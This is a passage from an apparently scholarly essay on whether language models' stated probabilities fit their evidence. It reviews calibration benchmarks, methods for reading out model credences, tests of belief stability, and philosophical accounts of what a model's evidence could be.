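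Larger models do better on average, though not uniformly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put ConfidenceBench's 200 unpublished four-option multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three times. Someone who guesses at random and says 25% can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the best ECEs on a set of proof tasks were 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, and it classes none of the models it tested as well calibrated.

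A quarter of the ConfidenceBench questions are meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models tended to give a probability of 25% on these but were right considerably more often, so they were underconfident. Their scores would be the same whether or not 25% fitted their evidence. If a model had no reason to favour any of the four options, 25% fitted its evidence and the extra correct answers were luck. If the model had read that most kiosks in Madrid are green, or if the wrong options looked less plausible, a higher number would have fitted better.

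### Confidence on open problems

Overconfidence has not disappeared from the strongest models. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It gave a probability for each and then, over almost three weeks, tried to prove or refute them. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly formulated, 87 remained:

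| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The model's probabilities summed to about 54 expected solutions, but it found 9. Its ECE was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by saying 50% every time. The probabilities were much better at ranking the conjectures. A randomly chosen solved conjecture had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. If the model had given every conjecture a 10.3% probability, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.093, but the probabilities would not have helped mathematicians choose which problems to try.

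There were only nine successes, some of the problems had similar solutions, and the attempts had no fixed budget. The model also chose the problems itself, so the experiment didn't test conjectures it would have rated below 50%. But the researchers found a pattern in its failures that looks like poor handling of evidence rather than bad luck. The model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction to a simpler problem as nearly a proof. It reduced the conjecture it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

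This record is higher-order evidence for anyone who uses the model. If the model gives 82% to a new conjecture of the same kind, a mathematician who has seen the table should be much less confident than that. Three of the eight conjectures in that band were solved, which gives 38%, or 40% by Carnap's formula with λ = 2. If the table is in the model's prompt, the model should also state a probability much lower than 82%.

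Grading can make such problems worse. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. A system that developers select for high marks therefore has no reason to abstain. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 75%, since 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. However, this rule rewards good decisions about when to answer, and a model could guess every time and still truthfully attach "10%" to its guess. Only a rule that scores the stated probability, as the Brier score does, gives the model a reason to state the right one.

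### Tests that record the evidence

Most of these experiments compare a number with an outcome without establishing what evidence the model had. Nobody can list what a model has retained from its training about kiosks or minimal surfaces. In forecasting, researchers can at least record what it looks up. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave eight models 287 yes-or-no questions about events after 1 July 2026 and let them search only material published before that date. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Searching improved all eight models' Brier scores, but even the best model's squared error was only about 31% lower than if it had answered 50% every time. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a constant 50% would have.

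The search records show that some of those forecasts went wrong because agents relied on unofficial reports over newer official statements, or applied correct evidence to the wrong case. These are failures to respond to the evidence, and would have been even if the forecasts had come true. Wang and colleagues also list cases where agents followed a public consensus that proved wrong. Those forecasts may still have fit the evidence, because a widely shared expectation is often good evidence, and good evidence sometimes misleads.

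A puzzle can put all the relevant evidence in the prompt. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short stories about hidden objects. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one. This leaves open whether it is in the blue box, so certainty doesn't fit the evidence, wherever the pencil turns out to be. Across 300 stories of this kind, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence in words and in 27% when it could reply "I don't know". When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5, meaning certainty, in 80% of cases.

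The model gave its rating without first answering yes or no, so a 5 might mean that it was certain the answer could not be determined. The marking was also lenient, because a 4 counted as uncertain even though only two boxes were left. With no reason to favour red or blue, the fitting confidence that the pencil is in the blue box is about 50%. An experiment could test for this by asking for that probability directly, without opening the box.

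## Does a language model have a credence that its stated probability could express?

Suppose a language model reads the story about the pencil, which is in a red, white or blue box but not in the white one. It then states an 80% probability that the pencil is in the blue box, although the story supports only about 50%. The model might also have an internal state that works like a credence in the proposition. If so, the statement may or may not match the state (faithfulness), the state may or may not fit the evidence, and the statement may or may not fit the evidence. These relations can come apart:

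| Internal state | Stated probability | Statement matches state? | State fits evidence? | Statement fits evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | Yes | No | No |
| 80% | 50% | No | No | Yes |
| 50% | 80% | No | Yes | No |
| 50% | 50% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| None | 50% | – | – | Yes |

If a developer made the model in the second row more faithful, it would move to the first row, and its statement would no longer fit the evidence. In the last row there is no internal state, so only the relation between statement and evidence is left.

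### Judging a number that nobody believes

People can judge whether a number fits the evidence even if nothing has the credence it expresses, and they already do this with printed forecasts. A newspaper has no credences, but if it prints "70% chance of rain", a reader with the meteorological data can still work out whether 70% is too high.

A stated probability can be too high for the evidence even when there is no forecaster to judge. Suppose an automatic weather station applies a formula to its readings and prints a probability of 70%. If the readings support 40%, the printed number is too high, even if nobody ever looks at it. In Hempel's terms, the probability relates a hypothesis to a body of data, and that relation doesn't include a believer.

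A number can fit the evidence, or fail to, only if it is a probability *of* something. If the wind scratched "70%" into the sand, the mark wouldn't be about anything, so no evidence could bear on it. The station's number is about rain because its builders designed it for people to read that way. A language model's "70%" is much more like the station's number, because the user's question and the ordinary meaning of the words determine what it is about. A "70%" spoken by a character in a story the model is writing is different, because it doesn't answer any question the user asked.

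Without a credence, it is harder to distinguish Aafira, who had the right number for a good reason, from Halim, who had it through wishful thinking. A station with a stuck printer that prints 70% every day will sometimes print the right number too. It makes no sense to accuse the station of wishful thinking, but an engineer can change the readings and see whether the number changes. The same test works for a model. If a researcher deletes the sentence about the white box from the story, a stated 50% should fall to about 33%.

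A critic can therefore say that 80% is too high for the pencil story without settling whether the model believes anything. The model's internal state matters for other purposes, such as judging whether it is honest and predicting what it will do next.

### What developers have asked for

Developers say they aim for more than one of these relations. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, quote two papers by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In the first, from 2021, the researchers call for a model that gives accurate information and is "honest about itself and its internal state". Honesty about an internal state is faithfulness, while accuracy relates the statement to the facts rather than the evidence.

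The goal in the other paper, from 2022, is systems that "accurately and faithfully evaluate their level of confidence in their own knowledge and reasoning". This goal is also mainly about faithfulness, and it assumes that the systems have a level of confidence to evaluate. Neither passage requires that the evidence support that level of confidence.

If developers only want users to know how much weight to give an answer, calibrated numbers are enough. Keeling and Street point out that, for this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the numbers express any credence. But a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. Researchers who want honest models regard that as insufficient, which suggests they think the model has something to report honestly when it states a probability.

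### Asking, repeating and reading token probabilities

Researchers have several ways of getting a probability from a model, called readouts. Keeling and Street illustrate three of them with the film *Fight Club*, which David Fincher directed:

- Ask the model how confident it is that Fincher directed the film. If it replies "75%", take its credence to be 0.75.
- Ask who directed the film 100 times. If the answer is Fincher 95 times, take the model to be about 95% confident. If it is Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, take it to be about 40% confident of Fincher.
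- Ask whether "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is true or false, and read off the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the next token. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model computes a probability for every token that could come next.

Keeling and Street claim that scientists who use these methods to attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. They think it is plausible that models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They also claim that even if models have credences, the readouts may not track them, in which case the credences that scientists attribute to models would generally be wrong.

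A credence here means a real mental state that helps to cause behaviour, as opposed to a convenient summary of someone's choices. The best argument that models have credences is that having them would explain what models can do. For example, a model can move around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about the layout might explain this, but the model might instead be relying on statistical patterns in language.

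Researchers can also train a probe, a separate program that reads a model's internal activity, to distinguish true sentences from false ones better than chance. This shows that the activity carries information about truth. Keeling and Street reply that the state carrying this information might not be a belief, and that even if it is, the belief might not come in degrees.

Some of their doubts about the readouts are stronger than others. They object to asking a model on the grounds that it chooses its words by weighted random sampling, so "75%" is only one of the numbers it might have given. That is a good reason to ask more than once, but a noisy measurement can still be informative. They agree that if nearly all of 100 replies fell between 93% and 97%, it would be plausible to infer a credence of about 95%.

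The results of repeated sampling depend on settings that the user controls, such as the temperature, which determines how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75 and "No" 0.25. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 0.90 and 0.10, and at 2 they become 0.63 and 0.37, although nothing the model learned in training has changed. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1 and sampling from all the tokens, because this reproduces the probabilities the model learned. They still see no positive reason why the frequency of an answer should match a credence. In people, it often doesn't. Someone who is 60% confident that Fincher directed the film will probably name him every time she is asked, not 60 times out of 100.

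Token probabilities raise a different problem, because they are probabilities of words rather than of the propositions that credences are about. A model that would affirm that Fincher directed the film might say "Yes", "sure" or "absolutely", so the probability of "Yes" alone is too low to be its credence that he did.

### A credence defined by assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, try to solve this problem. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes" and "yeah". They do the same for replies that dissent. The model's credence in p is then

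cr(p) = assent / (assent + dissent)

If the assenting replies have a total probability of 0.60, the dissenting ones have 0.15 and all others have 0.25, the credence is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. The formula leaves out the 0.25 because those replies, such as a refusal to discuss the question, don't indicate how strongly the model believes p.

Keeling and Street reject the same formula because they see no reason to leave out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to p. Hofweber and colleagues exclude most hedged replies so that they can ask whether a model's hedges match its credence. But suppose a model gives assent 0.04, dissent 0.01 and "I'm not sure" 0.95. The formula again gives a credence of 0.80, which is hard to accept for a model that would nearly always say it was unsure. Keeling and Street add that rewording the question without changing its meaning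 can change the probabilities.

Hofweber and colleagues describe the credences they attribute to a model as "revealed" beliefs and acknowledge that their method won't work for a model that can lie. This limits its use in testing faithfulness. If a credence is defined by how the model would answer one question, comparing it with a stated probability only compares two of the model's outputs.

Their other argument concerns whether a model has beliefs at all. A dictionary and animal tracks in the snow both carry information, but neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything. According to Hofweber and colleagues, a belief differs from other representations in being defective if it is false. Falsely believing that one is the head chef at a French restaurant is a mistake in a way that merely imagining it is not.

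A pre-trained model, which has only learned to continue text, has no states that are held to this standard. Its states are supposed to help predict text, so a false representation that helps is working as it should. But developers usually train the model further, for example by having people rate its replies and adjusting it to produce replies that would be rated higher. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if the ratings reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the model's states are for, and those states can become beliefs.

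By the same argument, whether a model ought to be coherent depends on what it is trained to do. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a pre-trained model might give more than 50% to both a proposition and its negation and still represent its training data correctly. A model tuned for truthfulness has a different aim, so the accuracy argument for coherence applies to it just as it does to people. Its credences may still be incoherent, and that failure would be hard to interpret because the model also learned from contradictory text.

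Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters can reward only what they believe to be true. They also think conditionalization doesn't yet apply to models, because it is unclear what a model's evidence is. If they are right about this, a model could have a credence without there being a settled way to tell whether it fits the model's evidence.

### Conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, put less weight on what a model is trained to do. Evolution selects for leaving descendants, they note, yet people track the truth in at least some domains, so a program trained to predict text might do so too. They propose looking inside the model for a representation that meets four conditions, each of which can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

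- **Accuracy.** On settled questions that the model should get right, such as whether Paris is the capital of France, what researchers decode from the representation should be mostly true. Graded beliefs should do well on a measure such as the Brier score.
- **Coherence.** The decoded beliefs should roughly obey logic and the probability axioms, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations of sentences.
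- **Uniformity.** The same representation, decoded in the same way, should work for different subjects.
- **Use.** The representation should help to determine what the model outputs.

Herrmann and Levinstein consider requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, which would be closer to requiring that they fit the evidence. They decide against it mainly because it is hard to know which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after training on most of the high-quality internet. Their accuracy condition covers only settled questions, so a model could meet all four of their conditions even if its evidence doesn't support its credences on harder questions.

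No single condition is sufficient. Other researchers had built a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is also too weak, because the property of being believed by most Westerners might satisfy it about as well as truth does.

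### Do models act on their confidence?

Testing the condition of use requires an experiment that changes a model's internal confidence and observes the effect. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) ran one in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the token probability of the chosen answer, adjusted to improve its calibration, and separately asked each model how confident it was. Then they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Low confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of other possible factors, such as the question's topic.

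For the causal test, they compared Gemma's internal activity on 25 questions where it clearly preferred an answer to abstaining (0.64 to 0.12, on average) with its activity on 25 where it barely did (0.29 to 0.27). Adding the difference to Gemma's activity made it abstain less often, and subtracting the difference had the opposite effect.

This is good evidence that something like confidence guides Gemma's behaviour. It is less clear that this is confidence *in the answer*, because the two groups of questions also differed in how strongly Gemma leaned towards abstaining. The researchers attribute the effect mainly to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the answers. But they take confidence to be the probability that Gemma chooses each option, which is already close to the behaviour it is meant to explain.

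The stated numbers also predicted abstention, even though they were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) investigates what these numbers measure. A model answered a question and rated its confidence without being told what would follow. Later it saw its answer and either committed to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or replaced it with "I don't know". Kumaran tested four models, all answering without step-by-step reasoning, on each of two sets of questions.

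Kumaran first measured how often each confidence signal was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The token probabilities scored 62% to 80%, and the numerical ratings scored 51% to 68%. Kumaran then measured how well the same signals predicted the model's later decision to commit or abstain. On this test, the numerical ratings typically scored 20 percentage points higher than they had on correctness, while the token probabilities scored only about 2 points higher.

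A gap like this doesn't show that the ratings are flawed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated person is 80% confident in half of her answers and 60% confident in the rest, and she commits only to the first half. Her confidence predicts her decisions perfectly, but it scores only 62% at predicting which answers are correct, because many of her 60% answers are right and some of her 80% answers are wrong.

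Kumaran addresses this problem by removing from the stated confidence everything the token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit, but it was little better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right. Stated confidence also tracked commitment more closely than correctness in four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects readiness to stand by an answer.

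This is a problem for users who treat the number as the probability that the answer is right. It is less of a problem for the idea that the number expresses a credence, since credences are supposed to guide action. An overconfident person's confidence also predicts what she will do better than it predicts whether she is right. A model's number might accurately report an internal state that fits the evidence badly. The more serious problem for this idea is that token probabilities carried information about correctness that the stated numbers lacked. If both reflect some kind of internal confidence, the model has at least two kinds, and Kumaran's results don't determine which one should be called its credence.

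### Readouts that part company

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) treats two states as holding the same belief only if every readout agrees, both now and after the same new evidence. Tran (2026) found in *Not One Belief* that readouts can disagree even about whether a model's confidence is rising or falling.

Tran asked models short factual questions and then sent one of four follow-up messages, which asked again, agreed with the answer, or called it wrong and offered either a false answer or the true one. The fullest results are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model released in 2024, on 200 trivia questions. Tran followed four signals through the same conversations:

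| Signal | What it did after the follow-up |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was flat or rising |
| Likelihood of the answer's words | Often rose on the same turns |
| Probe trained to separate right first answers from wrong ones | Rose when the answer stayed wrong and also when it changed from wrong to right |
| Probability of "true" when asked about its own answer | Barely moved, except when the user offered a false answer |

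In that last case, the probability fell by about 0.26 on average, and by 0.85 when the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

Tran argues that two measures cannot both estimate a single underlying confidence if they respond to different messages and disagree about the same conversation. This is a little too strong, since two thermometers can disagree about the same air temperature when one of them is in the sun. But anyone defending a single credence this way would have to say which measure is distorted and by what, rather than just choose the one that gives a sensible answer. The finding about the probe is also less general than the rest. On questions outside the probe's training set, it held for Qwen2.5-7B, with some support from Llama-3-8B, but not for the other four models.

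### How stable are a model's beliefs?

A single number also leaves out how easily a model would abandon a belief. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is more fragile than its belief about Paris, although the two look equally strong when considered alone.

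To measure this, they use a probe to sort sentences into those the model believes, those it disbelieves and those on which it suspends judgment. For a believed sentence P, they take every other sentence x that the model does not disbelieve and apply a probe to "Given x, P". The stability of P is the fraction of these sentences for which the probe's probability stays above a threshold for belief. If there are 1,000 such sentences and the probability falls below the threshold for 120 of them, the stability of P is 0.88. In the 12 models they tested, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters, the typical stability was 0.88 for sentences about the locations of cities, 0.71 for the uses of medicines and 0.74 for the definitions of words.

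A sentence's probability alone accounted for less than half of the variation in stability. Dies and colleagues then paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stabilities, and had a simulated user dispute each belief three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for its initial answer moved more on average when the belief was less stable. The differences were small, typically 1 to 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations, and entirely below zero in one.

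The probabilities themselves were almost never exactly coherent, with at most 0.21% of pairs of sentences passing every test. But they were close. Changing each probability by typically 1.5 percentage points would have made them coherent for cities, and by about 5 or 6 points for the other subjects. This near-coherence partly satisfies Herrmann and Levinstein's second condition, though Dies and colleagues caution that their probe doesn't measure a uniquely defined credence. Stability also doesn't guarantee that a credence fits the evidence, since a false belief that survives all counterevidence is very stable.

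### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

The best evidence that strong models have something like a credence comes from *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). In it, Smolin and Wilder test whether one number per case can predict everything a model says and does about that case. Interpretationists favour this kind of test because they hold that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has those beliefs.

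Smolin and Wilder tested models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce a higher average result. For each case, they gave the model 16 separate prompts. One asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rating on a five-step scale, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

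Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, one prompt told the model to act if the probability was above 20%, another made missing a real case four times as bad as a false alarm, and the third offered a bet that won four points if the event occurred and lost one if it didn't. Anyone who maximizes the expected result should act above 20% in all three.

The statistical model gives each case a hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1. For each decision, it assumes that

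log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

where b is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes acting more likely. Smolin and Wilder estimated a and b for each prompt from one set of cases. In new cases they inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

For the strongest models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. They remained accurate even when the researchers left out a kind of decision or a whole subject while estimating the formula and then tested on it. Allowing two hidden numbers per case gave no detectable improvement. In the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions often depended on the framing. Many needed a higher degree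 of belief to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models tested, showed little of this effect.

In both Kumaran's experiment and Smolin and Wilder's, a model's stated confidence predicted its decisions. The results seem to disagree more than they do because Kumaran also compared the numbers with the right answers, which they matched poorly, while Smolin and Wilder's main test doesn't depend on whether the model is right. A model that consistently mistook healthy patients for ill ones, and acted accordingly, could do just as well on it. So the test helps show whether the model has a state for the number to express, but not whether that state fits the evidence.

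The conflict with Tran is sharper, but differences between the experiments might explain it. Tran's main model was small, and Smolin and Wilder also found small models less coherent. Smolin and Wilder gave each prompt separately, with no user pushing back, and compared only what the models said and chose. Token likelihoods and probes might still give conflicting results in a model whose words and choices are consistent. Repeating Tran's conversations with a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Terra would show how much of the conflict is due to weak models and how much to conversation.

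Smolin and Wilder's formula assumes that the stated probability is correct on average as a report of z, so a good prediction doesn't show that it matches z. The model's decisions are a better test of faithfulness. If a model says 20% but has a credence of 40%, it should accept bets that make sense at 40% but not at 20%. GPT-5.6 Terra generally acted near the thresholds in its instructions, which suggests that its stated probabilities are fairly faithful to whatever guides its choices.

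A sceptic can say that the model never stores a belief and just works out a similar estimate each time it reads the same case. Keeling and Street would want evidence of a state that causes the answers, and predictions of behaviour alone can't provide that. Kumaran and colleagues' intervention on Gemma provides some, though for a different model and task. Together, the experiments make it reasonable to say that a strong model has something that functions much like a credence when it answers a single question with the evidence provided. They give much less support for saying this of a small model in a long conversation.

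That state also seems to belong partly to a particular run. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case in five separate runs, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the five pieces of reasoning. Answers from one run still helped predict decisions in another, so the runs had much in common. But a user who asks the same model about the same patient in a new chat may get a different probability, and each probability could accurately express the model's state in the run that produced it.

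## What counts as evidence for a system without stable beliefs?

Suppose a user asks a language model how likely a small museum is to open on Mondays, and the model gives a probability of 80%. In another chat, a user pastes in a travel article that lists the museum as open every day, and the same model gives 94%. To judge whether either number fits the evidence, we need to know what the evidence was. The article is an obvious candidate in the second chat, but in the first there is only the question and whatever the model kept from its training. Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to have evidence, and their accounts differ even more when applied to the model.

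### What it takes to have evidence

In ordinary speech, evidence is often a physical thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) gives the example of a bloodied knife, which a forensics expert can put in a plastic bag. But a knife that nobody has found gives a detective no reason to suspect anyone, so philosophers ask what must be true of the detective before the knife can bear on her credences.

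Feldman and Conee hold that a person's evidence consists of their mental states. As Comesaña explains, this means that two people in the same mental states have the same evidence, setting aside states like knowledge that depend on the facts. If one person sees a snowball and another has a hallucination that looks exactly like it, they have the same evidence. A justified belief can be evidence for another belief, but on a popular version of the view, every such chain ends in experience, so that version applies only to subjects that have experiences.

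This requirement causes trouble even for people. *Evidentialism, Time-Slice Mentalism, and Dreamless Asleep* points out that a person in dreamless sleep has no experiences, though she still seems justified in her beliefs. Evidentialists can't explain this justification if it depends only on her present mental states and all ultimate evidence is experience. They could respond by counting stored memories as ultimate evidence. That would also help explain how a language model, which stores a great deal but may never experience anything, could have evidence.

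Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is everything she knows gives a different result for the snowball. The person who sees it knows that it is there, so that fact is part of her evidence. The other person can't have this evidence, because there is no snowball to know about. This account requires a subject with true beliefs.

In *Bayesian Epistemology and Having Evidence*, Dunn (2010) objects to the requirement that evidence be believed. If someone draws a red ball from an urn and holds it up in bright light, an onlooker might stubbornly refuse to believe that it is red. He then doesn't know that it is red, so on Williamson's view, its being red isn't part of his evidence. But refusing to believe something shouldn't get rid of evidence for it.

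Williamson replies that counting everything a person *could* know would give her too much evidence. She might be in a position to know each of many facts while believing only one. If a hypothesis is probable given all the facts together but improbable given any one of them, it would be strange to call it probable on her evidence. Dunn answers that being able to know each fact is different from being able to know all of them at once. This seems right, and it leaves the case of the red ball unanswered.

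On Dunn's own account, a set of propositions is a person's evidence if reliable ways of forming beliefs available to her would lead her to believe all of them. The ball's colour is part of the onlooker's evidence because he only has to trust his eyes to form a belief about it. The account requires only reliable processes that could produce beliefs, not experiences or actual beliefs.

The philosopher Ram Neta attacked a similar account with the case of a woman who is occasionally surprised to find herself believing that her brain is in a certain state. She believes this exactly when it is true, so the belief is perfectly reliable, but Neta denies that she has to adjust her other credences to it. Dunn replies that people want evidence both to be connected to the truth and to guide the thinker, and that no account can fully satisfy both wishes. His own account is meant for evaluating thinkers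 from outside. It suits anyone judging the probability a model states, though it doesn't guide the model in choosing one.

### When the evidence is itself uncertain

Conditionalization treats evidence as certain, and Dunn's account adopts this assumption. Richard Jeffrey's rule, which he illustrated with cloth seen by candlelight, drops it. Suppose an experience changes a person's credences in some possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true. Her new credence in any hypothesis h should then be

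c_new(h) = c_old(h | E₁) × c_new(E₁) + c_old(h | E₂) × c_new(E₂) + …

Aafira, the weather forecaster, was 50% confident of a clear evening. Her credence in sun tomorrow was 0.90 given a clear evening and 0.30 given a cloudy one. She then glimpsed the sky through a dirty window and became 80% confident that it was clear. Her new credence in sun tomorrow should be 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.78.

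Jeffrey's rule doesn't determine whether the glimpse justified 80%. Her odds on a clear sky rose from even to 4 to 1, so she treated the glimpse as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If she looks again through the same dirty glass and multiplies by 4 again, her odds rise to 16 to 1. She is then 94% confident of a clear sky and 86% confident of sun, even though the second look told her almost nothing new. The rule correctly updates her confidence in sun to match her new confidence in a clear sky, but she has to notice for herself that the two glimpses aren't independent.

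Language models often face uncertain evidence. A travel article may be wrong about the museum, and a scanned page may be hard to read. If the text is legible, a model can treat as certain that the article says "open every day" and conditionalize on that. Jeffrey's rule is more useful when no one can state what shifted a probability, as often happens with what a model has kept from training.

### Five places to look for a model's evidence

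Feldman, Conee, Williamson and Dunn were writing about people. The verdicts in this table are the present author's inferences from their accounts:

| Candidate | Mental states (Feldman and Conee) | Knowledge (Williamson) | Reliable processes (Dunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the context | Only if processing it gives the model mental states | If the model knows what the text says | Yes, if the model can report it reliably |
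| Training corpus | No | Only what the model still knows | Only what it can reliably reproduce |
| What the weights retain | Perhaps, as stored beliefs | Only truths that it believes and knows | Whatever it can reliably recall |
| What tools could retrieve | Only after retrieval | Only after retrieval | Depends on which processes are "available" |
| Its own written reasoning | Perhaps, as a kind of thinking | Only steps that it knows to be true | Only results of reliable reasoning |

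**The context** is the text the model processes when it answers, including the conversation so far and any documents in it. It is the strongest candidate for evidence because researchers can read all of it and change it. Feldman and Conee's account gives no clear answer on whether the context counts, because nobody knows whether processing text involves any experience. The philosopher W. V. Quine's account doesn't require experience. He thought evidence was the stimulation of a person's sensory receptors, and the tokens that enter a model are a fairly close counterpart.

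Williamson equates evidence with knowledge, so applying his account to a model depends on what it takes for the model to know something. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, turn five philosophical definitions of knowledge into conditions for models. One requires the model to believe everything that follows from what it knows, and nothing that contradicts it. A model that says Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami but gets a related fact about him wrong might fail this test, as people often would. By this standard, a model would have very little evidence. On an extreme reading of Williamson that Fierro and colleagues describe, a model knows whatever it outputs, so it could create evidence just by making a claim.

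Dunn's account handles the context better, because a researcher can test whether a model can report what a text says. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed. One source's earlier reports had been right seven times out of eight, and the other's four times out of eight. In separate requests, they asked each model to identify the source with the better record and to choose which claim to support. They then swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap did not change the balance of its choices. GPT-6 Sol always identified the better source, and the balance of its choices changed by 100 percentage points. On Dunn's account, both models had the records as evidence, but only GPT-6 Sol used them.

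**The training corpus** is the text that developers used to train the model. Without a search tool, the model can consult only the passages it has memorized. The rest is like the books a person read as a child and has forgotten. They help explain what she now believes, but they aren't evidence she has.

**The weights**, or parameters, retain a great deal of information from the corpus. Dunn's account counts as evidence whatever the model could reliably recall, which probably includes the capital of France but not the opening hours of every small museum. The account can't easily include something the model is 80% sure of, because it gives evidence a credence of 1.

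The weights may also retain an answer without the reasons for it. When a model answers immediately, it probably doesn't weigh the evidence on each side. Plausibly, though this is speculative, it combines answers from many relevant human texts, giving more influence to the kinds of source that have tended to be right. The combined answer can be more accurate than those of most of the individual people, but the people who wrote the texts did much of the weighing. Similarly, few of the people who can state Fermat's Last Theorem have worked through the proof. Their evidence is that mathematicians accept it. If the model gives 80% for the museum in this way, its evidence is at best that texts tend to describe such museums as open. Any reasons it gives afterwards did not produce the 80%.

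**Tools** such as web search let the model consult the museum's own website. Feldman and Conee would deny that the model has that website as evidence before it looks, just as they denied that the headstrong physicist had an objection he never heard. Dunn's definition depends on what the subject would believe at that same time if it applied the process, so it probably excludes a search that takes several seconds. Alvin Goldman's related definition of justified belief allows a short delay, and if evidence worked that way, a model with a search tool would have much of the internet as evidence. Failing to search is better treated as a separate fault from giving a number that doesn't fit the evidence the model has.

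Many models produce **written reasoning** before they answer. This text becomes part of the context, but it usually adds no evidence about the world. Amy calculated the last digit of a prime number to find out what her evidence already implied about her package, and a model may need to write out a calculation for the same reason. But the model makes a mistake if it writes "the museum is probably open" as a guess and later treats that sentence as a report. Reasoning written before an answer is more likely to have produced it than reasoning written afterwards, but the answer sometimes has another cause.

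### Why training is not conditionalization

A Bayesian who has forgotten her observations can still have a posterior that takes them into account, but only if she updated correctly at the time. The same condition applies to the argument that a model's weights summarize the evidence in its training corpus, even though the model no longer has the corpus.

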